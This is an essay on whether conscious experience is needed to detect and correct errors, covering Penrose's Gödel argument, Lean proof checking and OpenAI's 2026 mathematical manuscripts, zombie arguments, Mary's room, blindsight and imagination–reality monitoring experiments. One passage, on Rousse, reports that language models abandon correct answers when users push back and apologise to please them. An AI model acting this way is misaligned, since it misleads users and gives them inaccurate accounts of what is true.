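John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described how a machine might keep track of its own mistakes in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995). His robot stores its beliefs as sentences in a logical language. It can reason from a sentence only after the sentence enters a part of memory that McCarthy calls the robot's consciousness. The robot also records how it reached each belief and treats most of them as uncertain, so that it can revise them when new information arrives.

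McCarthy pointed out that constructing a Gödel sentence is a routine task that the robot could also perform. Like a human mathematician, it could then add the sentence to its old system to get a stronger one. McCarthy thought that if a critic replies that people can always go one step further, the dispute is then about technicalities of infinite sequences of systems, which have little to do with most human thought. Even proving Gödel's theorem does not seem to require a human mind. McCarthy (1990), reviewing Penrose's first book, cited a 1988 paper on automated proofs of the theorem.

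The robot's "consciousness" resembles Baars's global workspace and amounts to access consciousness, because sentences that enter it become available for reasoning and action. McCarthy's design shows how a machine could monitor and revise its beliefs, but not whether the machine would experience anything.

### From non-computability to consciousness

Even if Penrose had proved that no computer can match mathematicians, he would still have to show that conscious experience explains the difference. He imagines a system that is always right about whether a computation stops. Such a system could not be a computer, but nothing in its description implies that it has experiences. Gödel's theorem therefore does not show that human reasoning is non-computational, and even a non-computational process need not be conscious.

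Penrose tried to fill the second gap by suggesting that consciousness depends on an unknown quantum process in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Chalmers asks why such quantum processes should give rise to experience any more than computations should. He separates what it takes to simulate a brain's physical action from what it takes to produce awareness or to explain it. Penrose's argument from Gödel concerns only simulation. Chalmers thinks that computation is enough to simulate the brain and to produce awareness, but that neither computation nor physics can explain awareness.

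McDermott complains that Penrose treats insight, awareness and free will as one thing, so that a machine without a certain kind of insight must lack all three. He asks what this implies about five-year-old children, who are aware but cannot follow Gödel's theorem. Penrose's observation that mathematicians use their conscious minds also does not show whether they need the experience of recognising a mistake or only what Block calls access to it.

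### How Lean rejects a faulty step

Programs called proof assistants now do part of the checking that Penrose described. The user writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and the program tests every step against fixed rules. One of these programs, Lean, would reject the following old trick. Suppose that *a* and *b* are equal and not zero. Then

*a*² = *ab*
*a*² − *b*² = *ab* − *b*²
(*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*)
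*a* + *b* = *b*

Since *a* = *b*, the last line gives 2*b* = *b*, and so 2 = 1. The mistake is in the last line, which cancels *a* − *b* from both sides although *a* − *b* is zero. Lean's rule for cancelling a factor requires a proof that the factor is not zero. The writer cannot supply one, so Lean rejects the step. Lean does not need to understand what a number is to do this, and it would reject the step even if the conclusion were true.

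A writer can leave a gap in a Lean proof by typing "sorry", and Lean then marks the proof as incomplete. In August 2026 the AI company OpenAI released solutions to ten long-standing problems, and Quartz (2026) reported that their Lean proofs contained no such gaps. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model that found the solutions also translated them into Lean.

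Lean cannot check whether the formal statement is the one the writer meant. For example, Lean accepts a proof that 3 − 5 = 0 if the writer has specified natural numbers, which are never negative. Lean defines subtraction on these numbers to give zero whenever the answer would otherwise be negative. A writer who meant ordinary subtraction would have a valid proof of the wrong statement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives a similar warning about a set of 68 unsolved problems written in Lean. It had an AI system formalise 18 of them and says errors may remain, even though the statements have passed its first review.

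Penrose anticipated part of this limitation when he wrote that a guarantee of correctness must cover the rules themselves as well as whether each step follows them. Lean checks the steps, but people chose its rules and have to decide whether to trust them. Gödel's theorem also applies to Lean's logic, so if that logic is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. A mathematician who trusts Lean has reason to accept that sentence. A program with stronger axioms could prove it, but then someone would have to trust the new axioms.

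### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 groups of related results and come from a test in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs might contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs.

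The warning was justified within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae says that experts detected the error in the withdrawn papers. Neither account shows that the model caught its own mistake, an ability that researchers have tested separately in language models.

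Lean can apply rules to catch faults such as a sign error that breaks an argument. If Lean is not conscious, as most people would assume, then at least some mathematical errors can be detected without consciousness. Lean also locates part of the error's source by identifying the step that fails, but it does not show what was wrong with the idea behind that step or how to repair it.

Even a weak formal system can prove infinitely many theorems and still be unable to prove its own Gödel sentence, so the manuscripts would not refute Penrose's argument from Gödel even if all of them were correct. The release counts more directly against Feferman's view. He rejected Penrose's argument but agreed that mathematicians find proofs through understanding, which he thought machines could not share. If hundreds of the new proofs are correct, either a machine can find proofs of research problems without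 that understanding, or it has the understanding.

It is too early to say how many of these results are correct. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, told Scientific American that he expected most to be correct or fixable but some to contain possibly serious errors. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes his advice to treat claims that one AI agent solved a problem in a single attempt as unverified until others can test the model.

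The errors fit McDermott's objection that Penrose's argument is no evidence against algorithms that are as good at mathematics as people, and as fallible. A model that writes both valid and faulty proofs is not a sound formal system, so Penrose's argument does not establish the limit on it that he needed. People can correct its work with Lean or other programs, or by reading it themselves.

Mathematicians still have to judge whether a result matters and whether its formal statement means what it should. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant, and that only one had a Lean proof. Checking that a formal statement has the intended meaning comes closest to what Penrose had in mind when he wrote of the ideas behind the symbols. But OpenAI's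 model has already attempted a version of this task by translating its own August arguments into Lean. If mathematicians find that its translations reliably preserve the meaning, Penrose's defenders will have to explain why the task needs awareness when a program can do it.

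## What a system without experience would lack (1991 to now)

Penrose looked for a task that people can do only because they are aware. Other philosophers have asked whether a zombie is possible, meaning a molecule-for-molecule copy of a living person that has no experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* quotes an early description of a world of such beings, from G. F. Stout's 1931 objection to Huxley's view of consciousness. Stout argued that if Huxley were right, people would have built bridges, written books and debated materialism in just the same way even if nobody had ever had an experience. He thought this was contrary to common sense.

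A zombie would correct every mistake the original person corrects. It would measure the Müller-Lyer lines and stop saying one was longer, because its nerve cells would fire in the same order as the person's. So if zombies are possible, it is possible for a system to correct its errors without experience.

### From conceivable to possible

The philosopher David Chalmers made zombies famous in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). He used them against physicalism, the view that everything is physical, including experience. Chalmers's *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (2002) gives the argument in four lines:

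1. It is conceivable that there are zombies.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible.
3. If zombies are metaphysically possible, consciousness is nonphysical.
4. So consciousness is nonphysical.

"Metaphysically possible" means zombies could have existed, perhaps under different laws of nature. Chalmers thinks they probably could not exist under ours. To explain why their possibility would matter, he uses an image from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If God could have created a world with all our physical processes and no experience, he had to do something extra to put experience into ours.

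"Conceivable" has to mean that nobody could rule zombies out by reasoning alone. A looser standard would let in impossible things, since someone who has never seen the proof may find it conceivable that pi is a ratio of two whole numbers. To argue that zombies meet the stricter standard, Chalmers imagines a crowd of tiny people who take over the work of a brain, each using a phone to pass on the signals of one nerve cell. It seems an open question whether this system would have experiences. If the system could conceivably have none, Chalmers sees no reason why replacing the tiny people with nerve cells should change that.

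The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that people who claim to imagine a zombie have not imagined it thoroughly enough. He thought consciousness was a huge collection of abilities to handle information. A zombie has all these abilities by definition, so on his view it is conscious.

Many other physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. They compare experience with water. Before chemists analysed water, nobody could have worked out by reasoning alone that it was H₂O. But it could not have been anything else, since a different liquid in the lakes would not have been water. Experience may likewise be a certain brain process. If so, no brain could go through the process without having the experience, although we cannot discover this by reasoning alone.

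Chalmers answers that someone with a complete physical description of the world could work out that water is H₂O, but not that a brain process is an experience. He thinks that a connection we cannot derive from anything more basic is a law of nature linking two separate things, and that physicalists call the connection between brain processes and experiences an identity only to save their theory. Some physicalists reply that identities don't need to be derived, and others that we could not derive the facts about water from physics either.

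Other critics use the argument's own reasoning against it. Keith Frankish imagines "anti-zombies", copies of us whose physical make-up is enough to make them conscious. These seem conceivable too. If whatever is conceivable is possible, then both zombies and anti-zombies are possible. But they are physically identical, so the same physical facts would both guarantee experience and fail to guarantee it. Chalmers's best answer is to deny that anti-zombies are conceivable, but it is hard to see how he could show this without assuming that zombies are possible.

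### The error a zombie could not correct

Zombies would talk about experience as much as people do. A zombie that smelled coffee would say that it loved the smell, and some zombies would write books about consciousness. If they mean what we mean, their claims to have experiences are false, and they could never discover this by checking. Chalmers holds that their apparent judgements about experience are unjustified, whereas ours are justified because we are directly acquainted with our experiences.

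Illusionists, who hold that consciousness is not what it seems to be, object to this answer. Graziano (2024), in *Illusionism Big and Small*, compares two statements by an imaginary man called Bob. Neuroscientists can outline how Bob comes to say that there is a red apple in front of him. Light from the apple reaches his eyes, his visual system builds a simplified model of the apple, and that model influences his thoughts and then his speech. For Bob to think or say that he has an experience of the apple, his brain must also contain a model that depicts him as having one. Graziano argues that if experience cannot affect nerve cells, it cannot be why Bob believes he has it.

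A zombie Bob would make both statements for the same neural reasons. Graziano therefore asks what the model of experience represents. One of his candidates is attention, which the brain represents in a crude and partly false way, just as it reduces the complicated light from an apple to a single colour. He prefers "caricature" to "illusion" because a caricature depicts something real.

If Graziano is right, the belief in an intangible inner experience is an error that people could correct only in their judgement. Even a convinced illusionist would still seem to have such an experience, just as the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal after measurement. Chalmers objects that explaining why people say they are conscious removes one reason for believing them, but each of us still has a reason from our own case. An illusionist has to answer that this reason comes from the same inaccurate model.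 That may be so, but the general inaccuracy of brain models does not prove that we have no experience at all.

### An evolutionary use for awareness

Even if zombies are possible, experience may still have effects in people. A physicalist who thinks experience is a brain process can say it does whatever that process does, which may include correcting errors. Someone who thinks zombies are possible can also hold that experiences affect nerve cells in our world. But physical causes would then not fully explain human behaviour, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this conflicts with the evidence.

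Owen Flanagan and Thomas Polger used zombies to pose a related puzzle about evolution. They saw no credible account of why creatures with experience evolved if equally intelligent creatures without it could have survived. Chalmers answers that laws of nature may attach experience to certain physical systems, so experience need not be useful to have evolved. A follower of Huxley could give James a similar answer.

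Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025), in *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*, do propose a use for "experiential awareness", by which they mean the ability to identify the here and now and tell the present from the past. They take no position on whether this ability involves experience in the usual sense.

Sritriratanarak and Garcia argue that early animals with brains only reacted to what was in front of them. Mammals later became able to try out actions in imagination, but they imagined scenes partly with the same circuits they used for seeing. A small mammal planning its way along a branch might imagine a predator and set off its own fight-or-flight response, or even jump. Sritriratanarak and Garcia conclude that evolution had to provide a switch that lets the reasoning process turn such reflexes off. In their notation, a reasoning process R runs on a physical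 body P. Imagining a threat changes R to R′, and unless the switch has turned the reflex off, the reflex also changes P to P′.

Engineers can build machines without these old reflexes. Sritriratanarak and Garcia infer that machines could reach any level of intelligence without experiential awareness. This goes too far, even on their own definition. A robot that plans by simulating the future may have no reflexes to suppress, but it still has to keep track of which state of the world is the present one, or it might brake for an obstacle it had only simulated. Their own model of planning starts from the present state. The argument better supports the more modest claim that animals and machines that plan both need to mark what is real. In the model, a single on-off value does this, and a computer can store that value without any experience. The paper offers an argument and a formal model but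 no experiment.

In practice, engineers might find it hard to build intelligence without consciousness. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, agree that the two can exist separately in principle. But they find that general intelligence requires many of the features that theories of consciousness link to experience. On some theories, then, a machine designed only to reason well could also become a better candidate for experience.

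### Mary and the blue banana

In 1982 the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who lacks only one kind of experience. She has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts, though he later gave up this conclusion and became a physicalist. Chalmers mentions a partial real-life counterpart, the Norwegian biologist Knut Nordby, who saw no colours and studied how people see them.

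Dennett changed the story of Mary in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). He complained that readers "just imagine that she knows lots and lots", when the story says that she knows everything physical (quoted in Johann 2010). In his version, Mary's captors try to trick her by showing her a bright blue banana as her first coloured object. She immediately tells them that bananas are yellow and this one is blue.

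Mary can do this because she has already worked out how a blue object and a yellow object would each affect her nervous system, including which thoughts each would dispose her to have. Although she has never seen a colour before, she notices that her reactions to the banana match her prediction for blue. She knows that bananas are yellow, so she can tell that something is wrong, and she blames her captors rather than her books.

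Her success depends on which relations she knows, and those among colours would not be enough. Suppose Mary knew only the order of the names of twelve hues evenly spaced around a ring. If she saw all twelve at once, she could arrange them in a ring by similarity, but she could attach the names in 24 ways, starting at any hue and going in either direction. Seeing only a banana would give her even less information. Real colours are less symmetrical. Strong yellows are lighter than strong blues, for example, so her experience of greys might help her tell them apart. *Why Do Colours Look The Way They Do?* considers whether a Mary who does not automatically know what is happening in her brain could tell which colour is which after seeing them all for the first time. Dennett's Mary has an easier task because she also knows how each colour is related to her own reactions, which she can observe.

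One objection is that colours do not have distinctive enough effects for this to work, since nobody has a special way of behaving towards navy blue or lime green. In *A thought experiment*, Dennett answers that this seems so only because people think of colours as simple, as the philosopher David Hume did. Hume himself gave a counterexample, in which someone who has seen every shade of blue but one can still imagine the missing shade. Nobody could do this if each colour were a simple quality that people could know only by seeing it. Dennett takes colour experience to be complex, with parts that can be related to one another and to behaviour.

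A defender of Jackson can accept everything in the story and still say that Mary relied on a new experience. On this reading, she learned what blue is like when she looked at the banana, then matched what she saw to her notes before announcing the trick. Dennett replies that her reactions include thoughts and dispositions, that she could predict all of these from physics alone, and that she would then have nothing left to learn. *What RoboDennett still doesn't know* (2005) criticises a later version of Dennett's argument and traces the disagreement to his claim that there is no fact of the matter about what subjective experience consists in. Someone who thinks there is such a fact will not accept a complete list of reactions as sufficient.

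Whether Mary needs the experience to spot the trick matters more for error correction than whether she learns something. The story shows at most that she does not need to have seen colour before. She may still need her current experience, but only because she has no other way to find out how she is reacting. If she had a display of her visual system's activity, she could check that against her notes instead. A camera that measures wavelengths could also spot the blue banana if it had a table of the usual colours of fruit.

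Some physicalists say that Mary gains an ability rather than a fact when she leaves the room. She can now recognise blue at a glance, without calculating anything. On this view, experience would be a quicker way to notice a wrong colour, or would at least come with one.

### Whether an unconscious perception can be a reason

If Mary's reactions had guided her without her noticing them, she might have blurted out "blue" and been right, but she may have had no reason to believe it. The philosopher Declan Smithies argued in *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019) that only conscious perception justifies a belief by itself. He thinks that a person must be able to find their reasons for a belief by reflecting, and that unconscious perception doesn't provide reasons they can find this way.

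Patients with blindsight seem to fit this view. A patient who correctly guesses that there is an X in the blind field does not seem entitled to believe it, whereas someone who sees the X does. If the patient learns that 90 of his last 100 guesses were right, he has a reason to be fairly confident about the next one. But Smithies can say that this reason comes from a record the patient consciously understands, just as someone can trust a thermometer after learning that it is accurate.

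Jacob Berger, Bence Nanay and Jake Quilty-Dunn defended the opposite view in 2018, arguing that anyone who gives conscious perception a special power to justify beliefs faces a dilemma. If consciousness is a matter of function, such as making information widely available in the brain, current theories do not explain why that function should turn a perception into a reason. If it is something else, it is mysterious why consciousness should matter to justification at all. Philosophers who think a belief is justified when a reliable process produces it can also accept unconscious reasons, because unconscious perception is often reliable.

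Real blindsight is a poor test of these views because the patients lack access as well as experience, and some may have faint conscious vision. Block's 1995 paper describes an imaginary patient who would make a better test. This "super-blindsighter" has learned to guess without prompting, so the thought that there is an X on the left simply comes to him, as the solution to a problem can. He can reason from this thought and act on it, but he says that knowing about the X in this way is nothing like seeing one. He has access to the information without any visual experience of the X.

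If the super-blindsighter is as entitled to his belief as someone who sees the X, then access is enough to justify the belief without visual experience. Smithies has to say that the thought is only a hunch until the patient has evidence that such hunches are reliable. This is plausible for the first few thoughts, but less so for someone who has had them all his life and never wondered about them. Ordinary vision is similar, since few people check that their eyes are reliable before trusting them. The patient is presumably still conscious of the thought itself, so the case does not show that a being with no experience at all could have reasons.

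The dispute is about whether a person is justified in changing a belief, not whether the belief will change. Even if Smithies is correct, an unconscious process could replace a false belief with a true one. On his view, a zombie that corrected itself would have accurate beliefs but no justification for them. The lack of justification would matter to a philosopher assessing the zombie, but it would not make the zombie more prone to error.

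### Answering for a mistake

Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, separates having experiences from being answerable for one's claims. A self-correcting system might also lack this answerability. A cat that runs to the kitchen at the sound of a tin opener presumably has an experience of expecting food, but it cannot turn that expectation into a claim and ask whether the inference behind it is sound. A person who judges that a food truck is closed has committed to a claim, and ought to withdraw it if the window reopens.

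According to Rousse, a system that is answerable in this sense must guide itself by the norms of a practice, form commitments about what is so, and keep them over time. It must register conflicts among its commitments and between them and new evidence, and be motivated to revise the mistaken ones and do so. It must also be able to explain itself to others. Rousse turns these conditions into design requirements for machines: a lasting record of commitments, a way of detecting conflicts among them, an intrinsic drive towards truth, and revision while the system is running when it is shown to be wrong.

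McCarthy's imagined robot, which records how it reached each belief and revises it when new information arrives, already meets much of this description. Rousse thinks current language models do not. They often give way when a user challenges a correct answer without evidence. If they treated their answers as commitments, they would sometimes resist. When a model writes that it was mistaken, Rousse says it is producing a reply that suits the conversation rather than withdrawing a claim because the world showed it to be false.

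A single apology doesn't show whether the system changed its answer because of the evidence or only because the user was displeased. An experimenter could separate the two by giving the system good evidence politely and bad evidence insistently. A system that changed its answers only for the good evidence would be responding to reasons in the way that matters for correcting errors. Rousse would still ask whether it held a lasting commitment and cared about being right.

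None of these requirements obviously involves experience. Rousse says that in people answerability depends on experiences, but reports that the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Peter Railton have speculated that a system could have the competence without them. Rousse suggests that such a system might act reliably yet be unable to care about being wrong. Caring could mean having a drive to look for one's errors and fix them, which engineers could try to build and a zombie would already have. If it means that being wrong feels bad, a system without experience cannot care, but Rousse does not name an error that it would therefore fail to correct.

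## Telling imagination from perception, and whether consciousness does it (2019 to now)

Any system that can imagine may mistake what it imagines for something real. For example, a person who wonders whether a couch will fit through the front door can imagine tipping it on its side and turning it through the frame. This helps only if the imagined couch moves as a real one would, but it would do harm if the person then believed the couch was already indoors.

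Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, use this example to explain why imagination and perception are easy to confuse. A brain could keep them apart by using a second visual system for imagining, but that system would need its own copy of everything the brain had learned about how objects look and move. Copying just the image of the couch would take less room but wouldn't help, just as a photograph of a video game screen isn't enough to work out what happens next. The brain can apply what it knows about real furniture to an imagined couch only if it imagines the couch with the system it uses to see. Brain scans, and more recently recordings from single nerve cells, show that people's brains do reuse this system, so activity in the visual system does not by itself reveal whether anything is there.

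Psychologists call deciding whether a signal or memory came from the world or from one's own imagination "reality monitoring". Some neuroscientists now think that reality monitoring also makes perceptions conscious. If they are right, human consciousness depends on a process that guards against confusing imagination with perception, but that process might work just as well in a system that experiences nothing.

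### Perky's hidden pictures

In 1910 the American psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine an object, such as a banana, at a spot on a wall while a hidden projector showed a faint picture of it there. Nobody noticed the pictures. *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (Dijkstra and Fleming, 2023) quotes a reflection from the study: "if I hadn't known I was imagining, I would have thought it real". Perky concluded that mental images must have much in common with everyday perception, according to Popular Science's *How does your brain know something is real?*.

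Memory poses a similar problem, because people can later mistake an event they imagined for one that happened. In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye argued that people tell the two apart by certain cues. According to the summary in Gershman's *The Generative Adversarial Brain* (2019), memories of real things contain more detail about how they looked and what they meant, and less about the mental work of producing them.

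Later attempts to repeat Perky's result often failed, and some found the opposite. Quanta Magazine's *Is It Real or Imagined?* (2023) explains that some of these studies tested each person many times. Once people realise that real pictures sometimes appear, they start to look for them. Dijkstra and Fleming therefore gave each participant only one trial with a real picture.

### Adding two signals together

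In their explanation, people tell imagination from perception by the strength of the image. Suppose that every image in the visual system has a strength, whatever its source, and that a person judges an image real if its strength is above 1.0. Imagery with a strength of 0.6 falls short, so the person judges it imagined. A faint stimulus of 0.5 would also fall short by itself, but if the person is imagining the same thing, the strengths add up to 1.1 and the person judges the image real. The person would also judge unusually vivid imagery of 1.1 real, even with no stimulus.

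The strengths also vary from moment to moment, so these outcomes are only the most likely ones. If the total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, imagery of 0.6 alone passes the threshold 9% of the time and the faint stimulus alone passes it 5% of the time. Together they pass it 63% of the time.

Dijkstra and Fleming compared this account with two others. In one, perception and imagery are separate signals that people never confuse. In the other, which Perky's result suggests, the brain treats whatever matches an intended image as part of that image and subtracts it from perception. The accounts make different predictions about a faint stimulus of strength 0.5 that appears while someone imagines the same thing at strength 0.6.

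| Account | Strength the person compares with the threshold | Effect of matching imagery | When imagery is more vivid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate signals | 0.5 | None | No link with the judgement |
| Imagery cancels perception | 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 | Fewer people judge the stimulus real | When people judge the stimulus imagined |
| The signals add up | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 | More people judge the stimulus real | When people judge the stimulus real |

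### One surprise trial each

Dijkstra and Fleming recruited 400 people online for the first experiment. Each person watched flickering visual noise while imagining a grating (a patch of parallel stripes) tilted to the left or right. After each trial, they rated the vividness of their imagery from 1 to 5. On the tenth and last trial, a real grating gradually appeared in the noise until it was just about visible. For some participants it had the tilt they were imagining, and for the others it was at right angles to that. The experimenters waited until participants had rated vividness before asking whether there had been a grating on the screen.

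The analysis included 272 people and excluded many who could not reliably see such faint gratings. When the grating matched their imagery, 41% of people judged it real, compared with 25% when it did not. In the matching group, people who judged the grating real had rated their imagery as more vivid on average than those who did not (3.12 against 2.16). Both results fit the adding account but neither of the others. The adding account also predicts a difference in vividness when the tilts do not match, but that difference was smaller and not reliable.

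Participants might have rated the vividness of the real grating by mistake. To rule this out, Dijkstra and Fleming ran a second experiment with no grating, and recruited until 40 participants with usable data had reported one. By then the analysis included 339 people, so about 12% had reported a grating that did not exist. Those who did again rated their imagery as more vivid than the others did, at 2.8 against 2.29.

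The 16-point difference in the first experiment may overstate how much the signals from imagery and perception add up. The analysis left out 36 people who reported a grating with the wrong tilt. This removed anyone in the non-matching group who mistook the imagined grating for a real one, but people in the matching group who made the same mistake were kept and counted as having seen the real grating. Some of the extra "real" answers may therefore have come from imagery alone. Those answers would still be failures to tell imagination from perception, but they would be weaker evidence that the signals add up.

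A single threshold for everyone also doesn't fit all the results. With one threshold, people with more vivid imagery should have judged the matching grating real more often, but those who dismissed it as imagined had reported slightly more vivid imagery on the earlier trials. Perhaps people with vivid imagery learn to require a stronger signal before judging something real.

Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that the threshold also depends on context, which may explain Perky's result. Her participants had little reason to expect a picture to appear on a wall, so they may have needed a very strong signal before they judged one real. With a threshold of 1.5, they would have attributed a total of 1.1 to imagination. This is plausible, but researchers could explain almost any result by adjusting the threshold afterwards, so they need to measure it independently.

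### Confidence in a false sighting

People can be mistaken about what is there and still sense that something is wrong. The 2024 study by Dijkstra and colleagues tested whether people's confidence reveals these mistakes and found that it does not. In two experiments, with 102 and 111 people, participants looked for a grating that was present on half the trials. In some blocks they imagined the same grating, in others a perpendicular one, and in the rest nothing.

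Imagining the same grating lowered the criterion for reporting one, from 0.22 to 0.01 in the first experiment and from 0.35 to 0.23 in the second, but did not reliably change people's sensitivity. Both results are expected if imagery adds the same amount of strength whether or not a grating is present.

A person who knew that imagining has this effect could allow for it by being less sure of each "yes" and surer of each "no". Suppose that without imagery someone's criterion for saying "yes" is 0.2, and they feel confident of a "yes" above 1.0 and of a "no" below −0.6. Both confidence limits are 0.8 from the criterion. Imagery lowers the criterion to 0. With full insight, the person keeps the old limits, which are now 1.0 above the criterion and 0.6 below it, so the two distances differ by 0.4. With no insight, the limits move down with the criterion and the difference stays at zero.

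Dijkstra and colleagues estimated this difference at −0.07 (95% interval −0.33 to 0.22) in the first experiment and −0.14 (−0.44 to 0.15) in the second. Given how far the criterion moved, full insight would have produced differences of about 0.4 and 0.25, so the results count against full insight but don't rule out a little. The confidence ratings were less conclusive, since confidence rose reliably when people said "yes" only in the second experiment.

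Participants' general awareness of the effect afterwards was also a poor guide. After the second experiment, they rated the effect of imagining the same grating at 68, on a scale where 50 meant no effect and 100 meant it made them much more likely to report one. But their ratings did not reliably match how much it had affected each of them.

### A reality signal in the brain

Dijkstra and Fleming had also reanalysed brain scans of 35 people in their 2023 paper. Parts of the frontal cortex and the anterior insula, a region folded beneath the surface of the brain, responded both to how vividly people imagined pictures and to how clearly they saw them. The patterns of activity for imagining and seeing were similar enough for a program to use one to classify the other, but it was right only 52% or 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

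Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* describes a 2025 study, led by Dijkstra, that scanned 26 people while they looked for faint stripes and imagined stripes with the same tilt or the opposite one. People again reported seeing stripes more often when they imagined stripes with the tilt they were looking for. The fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain that responds to both seen and imagined objects, was more active when people judged that the stripes were real, even if they had only imagined them.

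*A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* also reports that variations in this activity predicted individual mistakes, and it identifies a frontal brain network whose activity reflected the yes-or-no judgement. Dijkstra's team suggests that the fusiform gyrus adds up imagined and perceived strength, and that the anterior insula compares the total with the threshold.

The findings fit this account, but they don't show that activity in the fusiform gyrus causes the judgement. Someone who has already decided that the stripes are real may pay more attention to them, which could raise activity in visual areas. Dijkstra told Scientific American that her team plans to stimulate the fusiform gyrus to see whether this makes things seem more or less real, though the stimulation will be technically very difficult.

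### Lau's theory of consciousness

Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, interpret the scanning study as showing that higher brain regions monitor signals in the fusiform gyrus. Since 2019, the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau has developed a theory called perceptual reality monitoring, which holds that such a monitor makes perceptions conscious.

Some activity in the visual system comes from objects in front of the eyes, but some is random noise, some is left over from a moment ago, and some comes from predictions or imagery. On Lau's theory, a mechanism in the front of the brain assesses which signals reliably reflect the world as it is now, and a person consciously sees what those signals represent. The assessment itself is automatic and unconscious. Philosophers call this a higher-order theory because it holds that a perception becomes conscious only when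 something else in the mind represents it in the right way.

The neuroscientist Stephen Fleming and the philosopher Matthias Michel, who defend a version of the theory, argue that it explains why conscious perceptions are so convincing. People who have measured the Müller-Lyer lines may still feel inclined to believe that one is longer, because the monitor has classified the signal as real and knowing the measurements doesn't change that. Patients with blindsight, by contrast, can guess correctly about an object but never insist that it is there. Fleming and Michel suggest that the monitor does not select the signals that guide these guesses.

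On this theory, an unconscious mechanism checks the signals, and conscious experience is the result. When the mechanism makes a mistake, the experience makes it harder to correct, because the person has to overcome a strong inclination to believe what they experience.

Conscious imagery is a problem for the theory. People can vividly picture an apple without taking it to be real, so a signal apparently doesn't need to be classed as real to be conscious. Even the participants in the 2023 experiments who said there was no grating rated their imagery above 2 out of 5 on average. Fleming and Michel answer that the monitor at first classes imagery as real, in proportion to its vividness, and that other information then overrides this. They cite the experiments in which imagined and perceived strength add up. But those experiments used faint gratings in noise, which are easy to confuse with imagery,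 and few people seem to believe, even briefly, that the apple is real. A defender could instead say that the monitor sorts signals into noise, imagery and perception, and that only noise remains unconscious. That would fit ordinary imagery better, but then a signal could be conscious without being classed as real.

### Seeing far enough to plan

Fleming and Michel also ask why animals would have evolved a reality monitor, and begin with the speed of conscious vision. In one illusion, a rectangle placed between two segments of a straight line makes them look misaligned. This happens even when experimenters show the segments first and add the rectangle 200 milliseconds later. Fleming and Michel infer that viewers were not yet conscious of the segments when the rectangle appeared, because otherwise they would have seen the segments as aligned. In an experiment with a rapid stream of small bars,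 an event 450 milliseconds after the first bar changed how the whole stream looked. They conclude from such cases that conscious vision generally takes at least 350 milliseconds.

That is too slow for dodging a ball, so they look for a slower activity that conscious vision might serve. They propose planning, in which an animal works out what each possible action would lead to, and contrast it with habit. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may keep pressing it out of habit even when it is full, whereas a rat that was planning would stop.

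An animal has time to plan only if it can see danger from a distance. A beam of bluish light loses 63% of its strength over about 24 metres in clear ocean water, 2 to 7 metres in coastal or fresh water, and more than 25 kilometres in air. Fleming and Michel estimate that when vertebrates moved onto land, around 400 million years ago, their visual range increased about a hundredfold. They cite computer simulations of predators chasing prey. In these, prey that could see only as far as a fish does had no time to plan, and planning helped prey most when the terrain offered a moderate amount of cover.

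Animals that plan need reality monitoring because, as Sritriratanarak and Garcia also argued, they should not flee from predators they have only imagined. Fleming and Michel add that an animal with time to spare must know when it has looked long enough. They think one mechanism could do both jobs by estimating how reliable each visual signal is. On their account, most aquatic animals do not consciously see, although dolphins, whales and some coral reef animals may be exceptions.

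Ian Phillips rejects the argument that conscious vision is too slow to guide quick actions. He thinks people may become conscious of something quickly and then revise what they see. They might see the segments in line for an instant, then out of line, and remember only the revised version. Fleming and Michel had considered a similar possibility, but objected that people in these experiments attend closely to the stimuli and still cannot report how they originally looked. Phillips replies with studies of masking in which people detected a masked target much better when they had to answer very fast. They seem to have had the information briefly and then lost it. Fleming and Michel could say that unconscious vision produced the fast answers, but Phillips thinks they are not entitled to assume this. The illusions therefore do not show that conscious vision is too slow. Even if it is fast, animals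 that plan still need to tell simulations from perceptions.

Browning and Veit (2026) object to the claim about life in water. In *Evolution, time, and the observer*, they use evolutionary arguments and the senses of aquatic animals to suggest that consciousness evolved before animals moved onto land. They agree that slow decisions may have played an important part in it.

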